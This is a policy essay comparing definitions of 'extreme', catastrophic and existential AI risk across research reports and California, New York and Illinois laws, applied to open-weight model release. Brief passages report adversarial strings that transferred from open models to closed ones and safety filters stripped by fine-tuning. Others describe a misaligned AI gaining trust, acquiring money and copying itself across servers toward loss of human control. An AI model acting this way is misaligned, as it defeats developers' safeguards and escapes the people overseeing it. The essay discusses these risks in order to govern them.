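# Extreme Risk in AI Governance: How to Define It and Apply It to Model Release

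## What "extreme risk" means and where the term came from

In AI policy, "extreme risk" means harms so large that the ordinary rules for building and releasing software seem inadequate. The standard examples are an AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. People who use the term usually argue that some models need more testing, tighter security or a narrower release than most. They disagree on how large the harm has to be. One definition starts at tens of thousands of deaths, another uses a tenth of humanity as a rough guide, and one of the most influential has no number.

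That definition comes from *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a report from the research group Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which describes extreme risk as "risk of significant physical harm or disruption to key societal functions". Shortly after the report came out, a post on the online forum LessWrong, *To open-source or not to open-source*, discussed it. One reader, who admitted to not having looked at the report, found the post vague about which risks it meant and asked which parts concerned human extinction. Justin Bullock replied with the definition and added that Seger and colleagues seemed to avoid the terms "extinction risk" and "existential risk" (which also includes the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects), but were "implying something not too different".

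Anyone deciding whether to publish a model that might help someone kill fifty thousand people needs to know whether it is an extreme risk. It may well be, unless Bullock was right, in which case fifty thousand deaths is too far short of extinction to count.

### Risk, weights and release

A risk has a severity (how bad the outcome would be) and a likelihood. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 50,000 deaths and a certainty of 50 deaths have the same expected number of deaths, but governments plan for them differently, and people use "extreme risk" to mean the first kind. In all four definitions below, "extreme" describes the severity. None of them includes a probability, so an unlikely outcome can qualify.

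The models in question are foundation models, which are machine learning models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, with general abilities that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Seger and colleagues confined themselves to "highly capable" ones, those that perform well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a person or better. They avoided the more common phrase "frontier models" because the frontier keeps moving, and a model with dangerous abilities does not lose them when a better model comes out. This matters more for open models, which tend to trail the leading ones. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 essay *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the gap has been about six months for several years.

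A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers to make the model better at its tasks, and it costs far more than running a single finished copy. For the largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, Seger and colleagues estimated a training cost of $1.7 million to $3.4 million. Someone who already had the weights could run the model on rented processors for about $4 an hour. The weights took up about 129 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

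Open-weight release means publishing a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Seger and colleagues called this "open-sourcing", which they defined as making a model's weights and architecture (the code that specifies its structure) available to the public at no cost. In traditional software, the term also requires a licence that permits use for any purpose. Llama 2 doesn't meet that requirement because its licence restricts, among other things, commercial use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Seger and colleagues reasonably set the licensing question aside because someone planning an attack is unlikely to care about breaching a licence.

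The main alternative is structured access, in which the developer keeps the weights and people use the model through a service, often an application programming interface (API) to which their own software sends requests. Toby Shevlane, quoted in the LessWrong post, described it as a controlled interaction between the system and its user. The controls should keep the user from doing harm with the system and from modifying or copying it to get round the restrictions. In practice, the developer can filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. It can also inspect the examples that customers submit for fine-tuning, which is additional training that adapts a model to a particular purpose. Several other arrangements fall between these two, such as "gated" download, where the developer gives the weights only to people it has vetted.

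A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up all of these controls. Taking the file off a website doesn't remove the copies people have already made. Users can also undo built-in safeguards. Seger and colleagues reported that a user could switch off the safety filter on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting one line of code, and that fine-tuning can restore dangerous abilities the developer had trained out. The developer can release a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Most users want updates to ordinary software because they make it work better, but a safety update to a model often takes some ability away, so even harmless users have a reason to keep the old version.

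Vetting recipients only partly prevents model weights from spreading. Meta shared the weights of the original LLaMA model with researchers case by case, and a week later they had leaked online. Released weights can also affect other companies' models. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to find character strings that make a model comply with harmful requests, and the same strings then worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights were not public.

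### Four definitions

The earliest of the four definitions has little to do with releasing models. It comes from *Future Proof* (lead authors Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), a report in which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organisation, urged the UK government to prepare better for disasters after Covid-19. *Future Proof* used "extreme risks" as an umbrella term for high-impact threats with a global reach, covering both global catastrophic risks and existential risks. As a rough guide to scale, it noted that many research papers use "global catastrophic risks" to mean those that could kill 10% or more of the human population, which in 2021 was nearly 800 million people. The report treated only AI and biological threats at length, on the view that nuclear weapons and climate change already had policymakers' attention.

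However, *Future Proof* does not keep to that scale. It also discusses preparing for "the next extreme risk event", with Covid-19 as the previous one, and says Covid-19 killed tens of thousands of people in Britain and cost the country over £300 billion in 2020 alone. That death toll is far below a tenth of humanity. So in 2021 the term was already used for two scales of disaster, one close to the end of civilisation and the other closer to a very bad pandemic.

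The smaller scale carried over into work on AI models. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, GovAI and several universities, proposed a new kind of test for AI systems. Three of them, Jess Whittlestone, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung, had also been among Ord's colleagues on the earlier work. The paper suggested a new threshold for harm: tens of thousands of lives lost, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage. That death toll is between 8,000 and 80,000 times smaller than a tenth of humanity. The paper gives no derivation for the figures where it introduces them. They are about the size of Britain's Covid-19 losses as given in *Future Proof*, which may be a coincidence.

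An outcome could also qualify without reaching either number if it disrupted the social and political order badly enough. Shevlane and colleagues listed a war between states, a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse, and the widespread disempowerment of publics, governments and other human-run organisations. Such disempowerment would be about as bad as anything discussed as an existential risk, whereas many people would say that public discourse has already eroded significantly, with or without AI. They also wanted the harm to be extremely large "even relative to the scale of deployment", presumably to exclude products that do a little harm to each of many users, which adds up to a large total.

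Shevlane and colleagues gave the numbers in this definition as examples, so treating 10,000 deaths as a hard line adds precision that the original does not have. The paper covers only harms from misuse, where a person uses the model for harmful purposes, or from misalignment, where the model itself pursues goals that nobody intended. A disaster would fall outside the definition, no matter how many people it killed, if it happened because the model was bad at an important job.

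Seger and colleagues published their wording about physical harm and societal functions in the same year. They addressed the narrower question of whether to publish a model's weights, and their leading examples were new biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

The term reached the journal *Science* the following year, in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024). Its 25 authors included some of the best-known researchers in machine learning, along with the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The paper uses "extreme" in its title and abstract but gives no threshold for it, and describes the dangers under the heading "Societal-scale risks". That account is the broadest of the four. It ranges from social injustice and instability, through large-scale crime and terrorism, to an irreversible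 loss of human control over AI systems that could end in human extinction.

Shevlane and colleagues had already included misaligned models among extreme risks, and Seger and colleagues had mentioned models that copy their own weights out of a developer's hands, though they called this more speculative. Bengio and colleagues put loss of control at the centre and described how it might happen. A system with undesirable goals might gain people's trust, acquire money and copy itself across servers around the world. Control might also be lost without any such plot, if companies and armies that have to keep up with their rivals hand over more and more decisions to AI and stop paying humans to check them.

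They probably gave no number because they wanted strict rules to take effect automatically when AI systems reach certain capability milestones. Under such a scheme, regulators would look at what a system can do and would not first need to decide whether it counted as "extreme."

### How large is "significant"?

Seger and colleagues, by contrast, needed the word because their case for withholding some models depends on it. They used it in two slightly different ways. The report's summary uses a dash to join "extreme risks" to two harms, so the phrase reads as a complete definition that covers only significant physical harm or disruption to key societal functions. The body of the report refers to extreme risks and harms "such as" those two, which makes them examples and leaves room for others.

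The paper's summary and body treat disinformation differently. The summary mentions targeted misinformation after the definition, in a sentence about "other risks" that the paper also considers. The body lists highly persuasive personalised disinformation among the capabilities that could present extreme risks. A developer worried that a model is good at producing propaganda would therefore get different answers from pages two and seven about whether that counts as an extreme risk. Most people who quote the definition, including Bullock, quote the summary.

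Neither version helps with "significant". Taken literally, a broken leg is a significant physical harm to the person who has it, and nobody thinks that a model which might contribute to a broken leg is an extreme risk. Elizabeth Seger saw the difficulty herself. When Filan (2023) interviewed her for his podcast on existential risk from AI, she described the report's concern as significant societal, physical or even economic harm, and then remarked that the obvious next request would be to define "significant". Her gloss was that she meant the more catastrophic and extreme harms, which is honest but does take one back to the start. (Economic harm, incidentally, is in neither of the written versions.)

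Seger and colleagues attached numbers to the term only in a footnote, where they reported that Shevlane and colleagues "operationalise such extreme risks and harms" in terms of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or the level of disruption to society and the political order. Seger and colleagues did not formally adopt these figures, but the word "such" ties the figures to the category introduced in the sentence above. In the same footnote, they compared their focus with a policy from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that sorts models into safety levels. They wrote that their main concern was with the third level, where models show low-level autonomous abilities or substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with what people could do without a language model.

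So Bullock's reply was wrong about size. Tens of thousands of deaths would be at most about 0.001% of the world's population. An event of that size would be among the worst disasters of its decade, but humanity would recover.

Bullock guessed correctly that the choice of words was deliberate and that the term was meant to include the worst outcomes. Filan asked Seger whether she was mostly thinking of outcomes less severe than everyone dying or a permanent stunting of humanity's future. She said not necessarily. She was personally worried about existential risk and thought that several of the dangers in the report could lead to it. But she and her co-authors were writing for a wide readership, many of whom did not accept the arguments about existential risk, and she thought the case for withholding some models held up without those arguments. Extinction would certainly count as an extreme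 risk on this definition, but Bullock was wrong to think the term covered only the worst outcomes.

It is fair to question how much weight the interview deserves. The report has more than twenty authors, and according to a note on its first page, not all of them endorse every claim. Seger told Filan that this applied to her too. Anyone who applies the definition will also be working from the printed text, not the podcast. But the interview is compatible with the report, because the footnote gives a rough lower bound and the report sets no upper bound.

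### What the category was for

The lower bound matters because Shevlane and colleagues wanted the term to pick out dangerous models as well as dangerous uses. They saw a gap in testing: developers were already measuring bias, truthfulness, toxic language and the copying of protected text, but very few tests measured a model's capacity to do damage on a huge scale. Regulation had a similar gap. The European Union's draft AI Act, for instance, sorted AI systems largely by the setting in which people would use them, with extra duties for "high-risk" applications. But a model that can help design a weapon is dangerous even if its developer sells it as a homework tool. As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm if someone misused it or it turned out to be misaligned. Developers should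 take that into account when they decide whether to continue training the model, how to deploy it, what to report and how closely to guard the weights.

Seger and colleagues applied the same idea to one decision, whether to publish a model's weights. They thought open release was beneficial in most cases and wanted to identify the exceptions, where a developer should weigh risks against benefits more carefully than had been usual. The category was a precaution when they proposed it in 2023. They stated that they were not calling existing models too risky, and Seger told Filan that she thought no technology with the potential for this kind of harm existed yet, though she expected it before long. Her view that none existed soon became outdated, at least for cyberattacks. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten took it as given that AI systems had shown they can hack effectively.

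This kind of filter fails if the definition is read too narrowly or too broadly. If "extreme" means something close to extinction, the filter passes a model that could help someone kill fifty thousand people, which is the sort of model it was meant to stop. It stops far too much if "significant" covers whatever a victim would call significant. Seger and colleagues mention a case in which thieves used a cloned voice to steal $35 million from a Japanese firm. That is a serious crime, and the tools that make it possible may well need their own rules, but $100 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" could mean, is nearly 3,000 times the amount stolen.

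## How extreme risk differs from catastrophic, existential and extinction risk

"Extreme risk" is mostly about the amount of harm, while "existential risk" is about whether survivors could ever recover and whether the loss includes the future that later generations would have had. An outcome could in principle be existential without killing anyone. Researchers who distinguish a model that helps someone kill fifty thousand people from one that helps someone kill everybody usually care about recovery and the lost future as well as the number of deaths.

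### Existential risk and extinction

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect each person). Scope is personal, local or global, and intensity is "endurable" or "terminal", which gives six types of risk. The theft of your car is personal and endurable. A recession in one country is local and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Bostrom used "existential" for risks that are global and terminal.

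Bostrom used "terminal" for any outcome that kills its victims or cripples them irreversibly, so a lifetime prison sentence is terminal for the prisoner. He accordingly defined an existential risk as one whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This definition excludes a world war with conventional weapons, a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from all of them.

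Bostrom treated probability separately from scope and intensity, so "existential", like "extreme", describes how bad an outcome would be, not how likely it is. One of his examples is the first detonation of an atomic bomb, which raised some concern at the time that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. We now know this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counted it as an existential risk because the people deciding whether to detonate the bomb could not yet rule it out.

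Later definitions put more weight on the future. In the revised grid in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, existential risks are "transgenerational" in scope, meaning that they affect everyone now alive and every generation that could come to exist (Torres, 2015, *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*). In 2013 Bostrom reworded the definition to refer to the loss of humanity's potential for *desirable* future development. Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Future Proof*, gives a shorter definition in his 2020 book *The Precipice*: "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". The research organisation RAND (2024) quotes it in an assessment for the US government. Ord's examples include environmental damage so severe that the survivors can never rebuild civilisation, and a permanent, worldwide totalitarian regime.

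The US Congress defined "existential risk" more narrowly in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of Title 6 of the U.S. Code, as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Neither of Ord's two examples would count unless everyone eventually died. The United Nations' disaster office, by contrast, includes an irreversible end to human development. Anyone who uses "existential risk" in a new rule therefore has to specify which definition they mean, because the federal one excludes permanent tyranny.

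Even extinction has more than one definition. Most people would take it to mean that nobody is left, but according to RAND, some researchers use the term even if a small population survives, such as 5,000 people. The two definitions involve almost the same number of deaths, since 5,000 people are fewer than one in a million of those now alive. They differ greatly in the chance of recovery, because 5,000 survivors might conceivably repopulate the world. Philosophers also disagree about who counts as human. If everyone uploaded their minds to computers, some would say humanity had continued and others would say it had ended.

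### Global catastrophic risk

The term "global catastrophic risk" covers disasters that seriously damage human well-being around the world, whether or not humanity can recover. In their 2008 book, Bostrom and Ćirković marked its lower boundary only roughly, by giving examples on either side. An earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage would not qualify. An influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would, even if part of the world escaped it. They left open the thousandfold range in between. The tens of thousands of deaths that Shevlane and colleagues proposed for extreme risk are near the bottom of that range.

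In a later paper for the UN's disaster office, Cernev used the higher pair of numbers as a threshold. RAND pointed out that the world has already had several global catastrophes by this standard, including the 1918–1920 influenza pandemic and various wars, famines and totalitarian governments. Cancer also kills about 10 million people a year, and heart and circulatory disease kills more than 20 million. Hardly anyone calls these global catastrophes, so RAND inferred that the threshold is meant for new events that start suddenly.

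RAND acknowledged that a threshold for sudden events seems to leave out slow ones, such as the continuing harm from climate change, and that a threshold in deaths and dollars leaves out damage to government stability or quality of life. It kept the numbers but used them alongside other measures of harm.

Congress defined global catastrophic risk without using numbers. The U.S. Code describes it as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". "Significantly" is about as vague here as "significant" was in the definition of extreme risk. The Act also defines a much smaller "catastrophic incident" as a disaster that causes extraordinary casualties, damage, evacuations or disruption "in an area". A hurricane could qualify. Readers therefore can't infer the size of a disaster from the word "catastrophic" in American law, and the AI laws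 that some states have passed use their own figures.

### Where the categories overlap

The table applies four of these definitions to the same outcomes. Each outcome is assumed to have been caused deliberately by someone using an AI model, because Shevlane and colleagues covered only misuse and misalignment.

| Outcome | Extreme for Shevlane and colleagues | Global catastrophe at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion | Existential for Bostrom | Existential in the U.S. Code |
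|---|---|---|---|---|
| National blackout lasting weeks, with few deaths | Yes, if the cost or disruption is great enough | No | No | No |
| Pandemic that kills 50,000 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pandemic that kills 20 million | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Worldwide dictatorship that falls after ten years | Yes | Depends on deaths and cost | No | No |
| Worldwide dictatorship that never falls | Yes | Depends on deaths and cost | Yes | No |
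| Death of every human being | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The categories in the table are roughly nested as Shevlane and colleagues use the terms, with extinction risk the narrowest and extreme risk the broadest, because their extreme outcomes include the disempowerment of publics and governments. The nesting is less clear under Seger and colleagues' definition, which depends on physical harm and disruption to key societal functions. A permanent dictatorship is a standard example of an existential catastrophe, but it might take over those functions without disrupting them, keeping the power on, the hospitals open and the tax office running. If people gave in quickly, there might not be much physical harm either. Read strictly, the definition could therefore exclude such a dictatorship from extreme risk, which is surely not what Seger and colleagues intended.

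The two dictatorships in the table differ only in how long they last. In its tenth year, a permanent regime may look exactly like one that will fall in its eleventh. RAND similarly said that if civilisation collapsed, nobody might know in advance whether the survivors would recover. An official can count the dead within months of a disaster, but may never be able to confirm that it was existential.

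### Plotting severity against persistence

Recovery can be treated as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no judgement. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, takes this approach to situations where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. It scores scenarios on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun, which includes stopping both the AI system and any process it has set off.

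The researchers searched 130 publications for passages that described in some detail how an AI system could cause a particular outcome. Forty of these scenarios fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate what the outcome would cost. Six of the estimates came from existing work on the same or very similar events, and the other six were the researchers' own rough calculations. The scenarios included engineered pandemics, attacks on infrastructure, a large war and, in four cases, human extinction.

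The researchers then converted dollars into a score from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. The $100 billion at the bottom of Shevlane and colleagues' range scores about 75, and the $10 trillion for a global catastrophe scores about 88. That 13-point gap is a hundredfold difference in cost, so outcomes that look close together on the plot may differ greatly in cost.

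Stix and colleagues divided the plot into three regions. "Deviation" covers events below about $1.4 billion, which score under 62. This figure is adjusted for inflation from the $1 billion threshold that a 2011 US government assessment used to classify a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. "Strict" loss of control is the top corner, where the harm is total and permanent. Everything in between is "bounded", meaning it can be contained, though perhaps at enormous cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell in the bounded region, and the other four were the extinction scenarios.

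The result suggests that most concrete writing about loss of control describes disasters that humanity would survive, which is useful to know when defining extreme risk. But the evidence is weak, for reasons the researchers mostly gave themselves. They could plot only scenarios they could put a price on. They noted that extinction is unusually easy to price, which may have inflated its share. They also excluded human disempowerment as too uncertain, which removed existential catastrophes that don't involve extinction, such as a permanent loss of political control.

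The larger problem is that the plot's two axes, severity and persistence, use the same measurement. Stix and colleagues argued that longer disasters usually cost more, and the scenarios rarely gave enough detail to estimate persistence separately, so they used the same dollar figure for both. Each scenario therefore has the same score on both axes, and all 12 lie on a diagonal line. Stix and colleagues said that severity and persistence were nearly equivalent for these scenarios, though not always. As carried out, the method can't show a disaster that is severe and brief, or mild and permanent.

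They also called money an imperfect measure and suggested alternatives based on health or well-being. Pricing human extinction at $550 trillion means valuing each person alive at about $69,000 and people who would have lived later at nothing. A dictatorship with a healthy economy would score very low on a monetary scale.

Finally, persistence differs slightly from irreversibility. The researchers compared stopping a harm to stopping a row of dominoes from falling, which doesn't include standing the fallen ones back up. If a virus died out within a month but left too few survivors to rebuild, the harm would have stopped quickly but the loss would still be permanent. Anyone using the two-axis method to separate extreme from existential risk therefore needs to estimate the chance of recovery directly.

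### Sudden and gradual disasters

Most of the examples so far have been single events. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that most people also picture existential risk from AI this way and overlook gradual causes. In what she calls a "decisive" existential risk, a very powerful system causes an overwhelming disaster. An "accumulative" one builds up from many smaller harms that weaken institutions and the safeguards against other harms, until society can no longer recover from a shock it would once have survived.

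The older definitions allow for gradual disasters. Bostrom divided existential disasters into four kinds, and only "bangs" had to be relatively sudden. In a "whimper", a civilisation far more advanced than ours slowly but irrevocably loses the things we value. Bostrom was writing about a remote future, whereas Kasirzadeh is concerned with AI systems much closer to today's. RAND also included slow processes in its idea of global catastrophic risk, suggesting that the steady spread of AI into critical infrastructure might lead to the collapse of civilisation through a long build-up of harm.

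The best argument for taking accumulative risk seriously is that people may not notice when they lose the ability to turn back. Stix and colleagues called loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", in which it is hard to say when control disappeared and the damage shows up only later. Bengio and colleagues described a race to hand decisions over to AI, which could happen in this way, with each step making sense to the organisation taking it.

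There are also reasonable arguments for excluding gradual harm. A definition that includes it could cover almost any social trend that somebody thinks is bad, and no regulator could say when the threshold had been reached. Slow processes also give people time to respond. If unreliable AI makes a power grid fail every few months, engineers will probably remove it before the failures cause civilisation to collapse.

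This reply assumes that the engineers are still there. If the utility has dismissed them and the replacement staff cannot run the grid by hand, nobody can act on the warning from the early failures. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the harms leave people able to correct them. If they do, gradual harm is easier to manage than sudden harm, but otherwise the slowness helps little.

### Why keep existential risk separate?

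Bostrom argued that existential risks need separate treatment because humanity can't learn about them by trial and error. After an ordinary disaster, investigators work out what went wrong and governments change the rules. *Future Proof*, written after Covid-19, is an example of this learning, which would be impossible after extinction. Waiting for clear evidence of harm may be defensible for risks that society can survive, but for existential risks that evidence would come too late. Bostrom added that institutions and instincts formed by wars, epidemics and earthquakes might serve us badly here, because nobody has lived through an existential catastrophe.

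He also pointed out that the harm is greater if one counts future generations, by an amount that depends on how much one discounts them. Suppose humanity would otherwise have 100 million births a year for the next million years, or 100 trillion in total. If one gives every future life full weight, extinction is about 12,500 times as bad as the deaths of the 8 billion people now alive would be on their own. If one discounts future lives by 1% a year, those 100 trillion lives count as about 10 billion, and extinction is a little over twice as bad.

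Suppose a government can afford to remove either a one-in-ten chance of a disaster that kills 50,000 people or a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction. The first has an expected toll of 5,000 deaths. The second has an expected toll of 800 if only people now alive count, 1,800 if future lives count with the 1% discount, and about 10 million if they count with no discount. Two officials who agree on every fact and probability could therefore still choose differently, because they count future lives differently.

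That is a strong argument for using the lower category when writing a rule. Nearly everyone agrees that 50,000 deaths would be terrible, however much they value the distant future. Seger's report avoids the language of existential risk for much the same reason. Identifying an existential risk also requires deciding what sort of future is worth having, as well as how much to discount it. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential disasters included "crunches", in which human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", a stage at which technology has taken people far beyond their present abilities. On that view, a million years of peaceful and contented life much like today's would be an existential disaster, even though many people would choose it.

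Less severe harms also have precedents. Governments can use records of deaths and costs from past pandemics, blackouts and wars to estimate how large a new disaster might be and which precautions would help. The one-in-ten-million figure above is an assumption that no record of past extinctions could confirm. Bostrom and Ćirković themselves thought it would be perverse if studying possible catastrophes drew attention away from those already happening.

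These arguments are compatible. Irreversibility is a reason to demand greater certainty before accepting some risks, and precedents are a reason to set the threshold for special rules where people can agree on it and check it. A rule could require special scrutiny for models that might cause extreme harm, and much stronger evidence of safety where that harm might be permanent.

### Does preventing extreme harm prevent existential harm?

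For weapons and cyberattacks, a rule that reliably stopped AI from causing extreme harm would mostly remove the need for a separate rule on existential harm. An engineered virus can't kill everyone without first killing fifty thousand people, and a model that is no help with the smaller attack is unlikely to be much help with the larger one.

Rules that prevent large disasters may also indirectly prevent permanent ones. RAND described how the collapse of civilisation could later lead to extinction. The survivors might be unable to deflect an asteroid, for example, or might be left with nuclear materials and pathogens they could no longer handle safely.

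A safeguard can be good enough for catastrophic risk but inadequate for extinction risk. Suppose a safeguard stops 99 out of every 100 attempts to misuse a model, and there are 100 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If a successful attempt kills 50,000 people, the safeguard cuts the expected death toll from 5 million to 50,000, and the developer can strengthen it after the first failure. If a successful attempt kills everyone, a 63% chance of failure is intolerable, and no one will be left to strengthen the safeguard.

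Permanent harm can also develop without an extreme event. A government could use AI to watch its citizens and weaken its courts a little more each year, without ever reaching Shevlane and colleagues' figures for deaths or damage. Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk is even harder to address with a rule about individual models, because the harm may come from hundreds of them. Each developer could correctly show that its own model falls well below the threshold.

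## Setting the line for physical harm: deaths, injuries and money

The lowest thresholds in use are in law. California, New York and Illinois have each passed an act that requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk", and all three acts set the threshold at just over 50 people killed or seriously injured. *Future Proof* used a tenth of humanity as a rough guide, which is about 16 million times higher.

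California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. The full text is in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act applies to "frontier models", defined as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model did one of a few things listed in the act.

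The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, uses almost the same words, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the three definitions virtually identical. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from another firm, gives New York's threshold as 100 people, but that was the figure before the amendment.

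Developers also set their own lines. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out what abilities the company tests for and when it requires safeguards, covers "severe harm". To meet OpenAI's definition, a harm must kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

The table puts these definitions in order, along with some earlier drafts and SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 comes last because the only number in its definition is a dollar amount.

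| Definition | People | Money | Do injuries count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Future Proof* (rough guide) | A tenth of humanity, or nearly 800 million | None | No |
| Global catastrophe, as Cernev defined it | 10 million | $10 trillion | No |
| Shevlane and colleagues | Tens of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars, economic or environmental | No |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars, economic | Yes, if "grave" |
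| SB 53 in July 2025, and the RAISE Act before amendment | About 100 | $1 billion | Yes, if "serious" |
| SB 53 as enacted, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion, property only | Yes, if "serious" |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties", with no number | $500 million | Not specified |

A model that might help someone kill 5,000 people is far above the threshold in Illinois but below the one Shevlane and colleagues suggested. A drafter also has to make other choices, some of which can matter as much as the number.

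### Deaths alone, or injuries too?

The natural reading of SB 53 is that it counts deaths and serious injuries equally toward one total. On that reading, an attack that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody crosses the line, but one that kills 50 people and injures nobody doesn't.

There is a good reason to count injuries as well as deaths. A chemical weapon can maim far more people than it kills, and the number who die may depend on the wind or the distance to a hospital. A developer assessing a model before release can't know these conditions. If the model could help someone poison a crowded station, it is dangerous whether or not the victims would be treated in time.

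Including injuries means deciding which ones count. SB 53 defines twelve terms, including "deploy" and "property", but not "serious injury". If a contaminated water supply put 40 people in intensive care and kept another 400 in bed for a week, the first group alone would fall below the line, but both groups together would far exceed it. Whether the incident crossed the line would therefore depend on whether a week in bed is a serious injury. OpenAI's framework uses "grave injury", which sounds narrower but is also undefined. Deaths are much easier to count, which may be why Shevlane and colleagues counted deaths but not injuries.

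A drafter could also give injuries less weight, for example by treating ten serious injuries as one death. That would remove the odd result above, but someone would have to defend the ratio, and officials would still have to decide which injuries were serious.

Summaries of these laws often leave out injuries. The California Assembly committee that examined SB 53 described it in passing as covering risks of more than 50 deaths. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and European rules, refers to "greater than 50 fatalities". OpenAI introduces that phrase with "including", so injuries aren't ruled out, but an employee who screened only for 50 deaths could miss a risk that the act covers.

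### Should money count?

Seger and colleagues' definition has no financial test. Adding one has advantages. It would cover an attack that destroys an empty port at night, and insurers and courts already know how to estimate property losses. It would also cover harms that aren't physical. Under SB 53, a model that stole $1.2 billion without human supervision would have caused a catastrophe even if nobody was hurt.

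A drafter who includes financial losses has to specify which ones count. OpenAI counts economic damage, which could include lost wages and sales. SB 53 counts only damage to or loss of property, though it defines property as tangible or intangible. It also excludes falls in the value of equity (company shares). Without that exclusion, if bad news about a model cut the value of a $1 trillion company by 2%, the $20 billion loss would be twenty times the law's $1 billion threshold. Lost services raise further problems, which belong with disruption to societal functions.

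A definition that includes both deaths and dollars also implies an exchange rate between them. SB 53 sets its thresholds at 50 people and $1 billion, which implies $20 million per person. The July 2025 draft used 100 people, which implied $10 million per person. At the lowest figures the vaguer definitions allow, the rate is $10 million per death for Shevlane and colleagues, $100 million per person for OpenAI and $1 million per death for Cernev's global catastrophe threshold.

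The tests for deaths and for money have the same legal effect, so a drafter who includes both treats the two harms as equally deserving of attention. The drafter can still reasonably say that the tests are separate triggers and that nobody is trading lives for money. But the implied rates of money per death vary a hundredfold, which suggests that few people have checked whether they agree with treating the two harms as equal, and it would be a mistake to read the rates as considered views about the value of a life.

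Inflation will slowly extend the financial test to smaller losses, while the test for deaths and injuries stays the same. If prices rise by 3% a year, $1 billion will buy in ten years what about $740 million buys today. California has no routine process for catching this change. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review some of the act's definitions every year, but only those that determine which models and developers it covers. New York and Illinois require periodic reports that can recommend changes to any part of their acts.

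### Where 50 came from

SB 1047 was much more demanding than SB 53. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". An early version, summarised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that caused mass casualties. It also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes that a model committed autonomously, if they caused at least $500 million of damage. ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reports that the bill passed in August 2024 also had a combined test, which could be met by either mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Fortune (2024) reported the same two thresholds when the bill passed the Assembly.

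Newsom's veto had little to do with the size of the harm. In the passages of his message that the Assembly committee later quoted, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He then appointed a group of academics and policy experts to advise on a replacement.

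SB 53 was the result. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, describes a casualty threshold of more than 100 people. The committee's September analysis gives a threshold of more than 50. The financial threshold was still $1 billion, twice the figure in SB 1047.

The September analysis has a long list of amendments, which the committee said had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The list includes the higher revenue threshold for large developers, the lower maximum penalty, the removal of independent audits and "narrowing and refining various definitions". It doesn't mention halving the number of victims needed for a risk to count as catastrophic, which broadens the definition.

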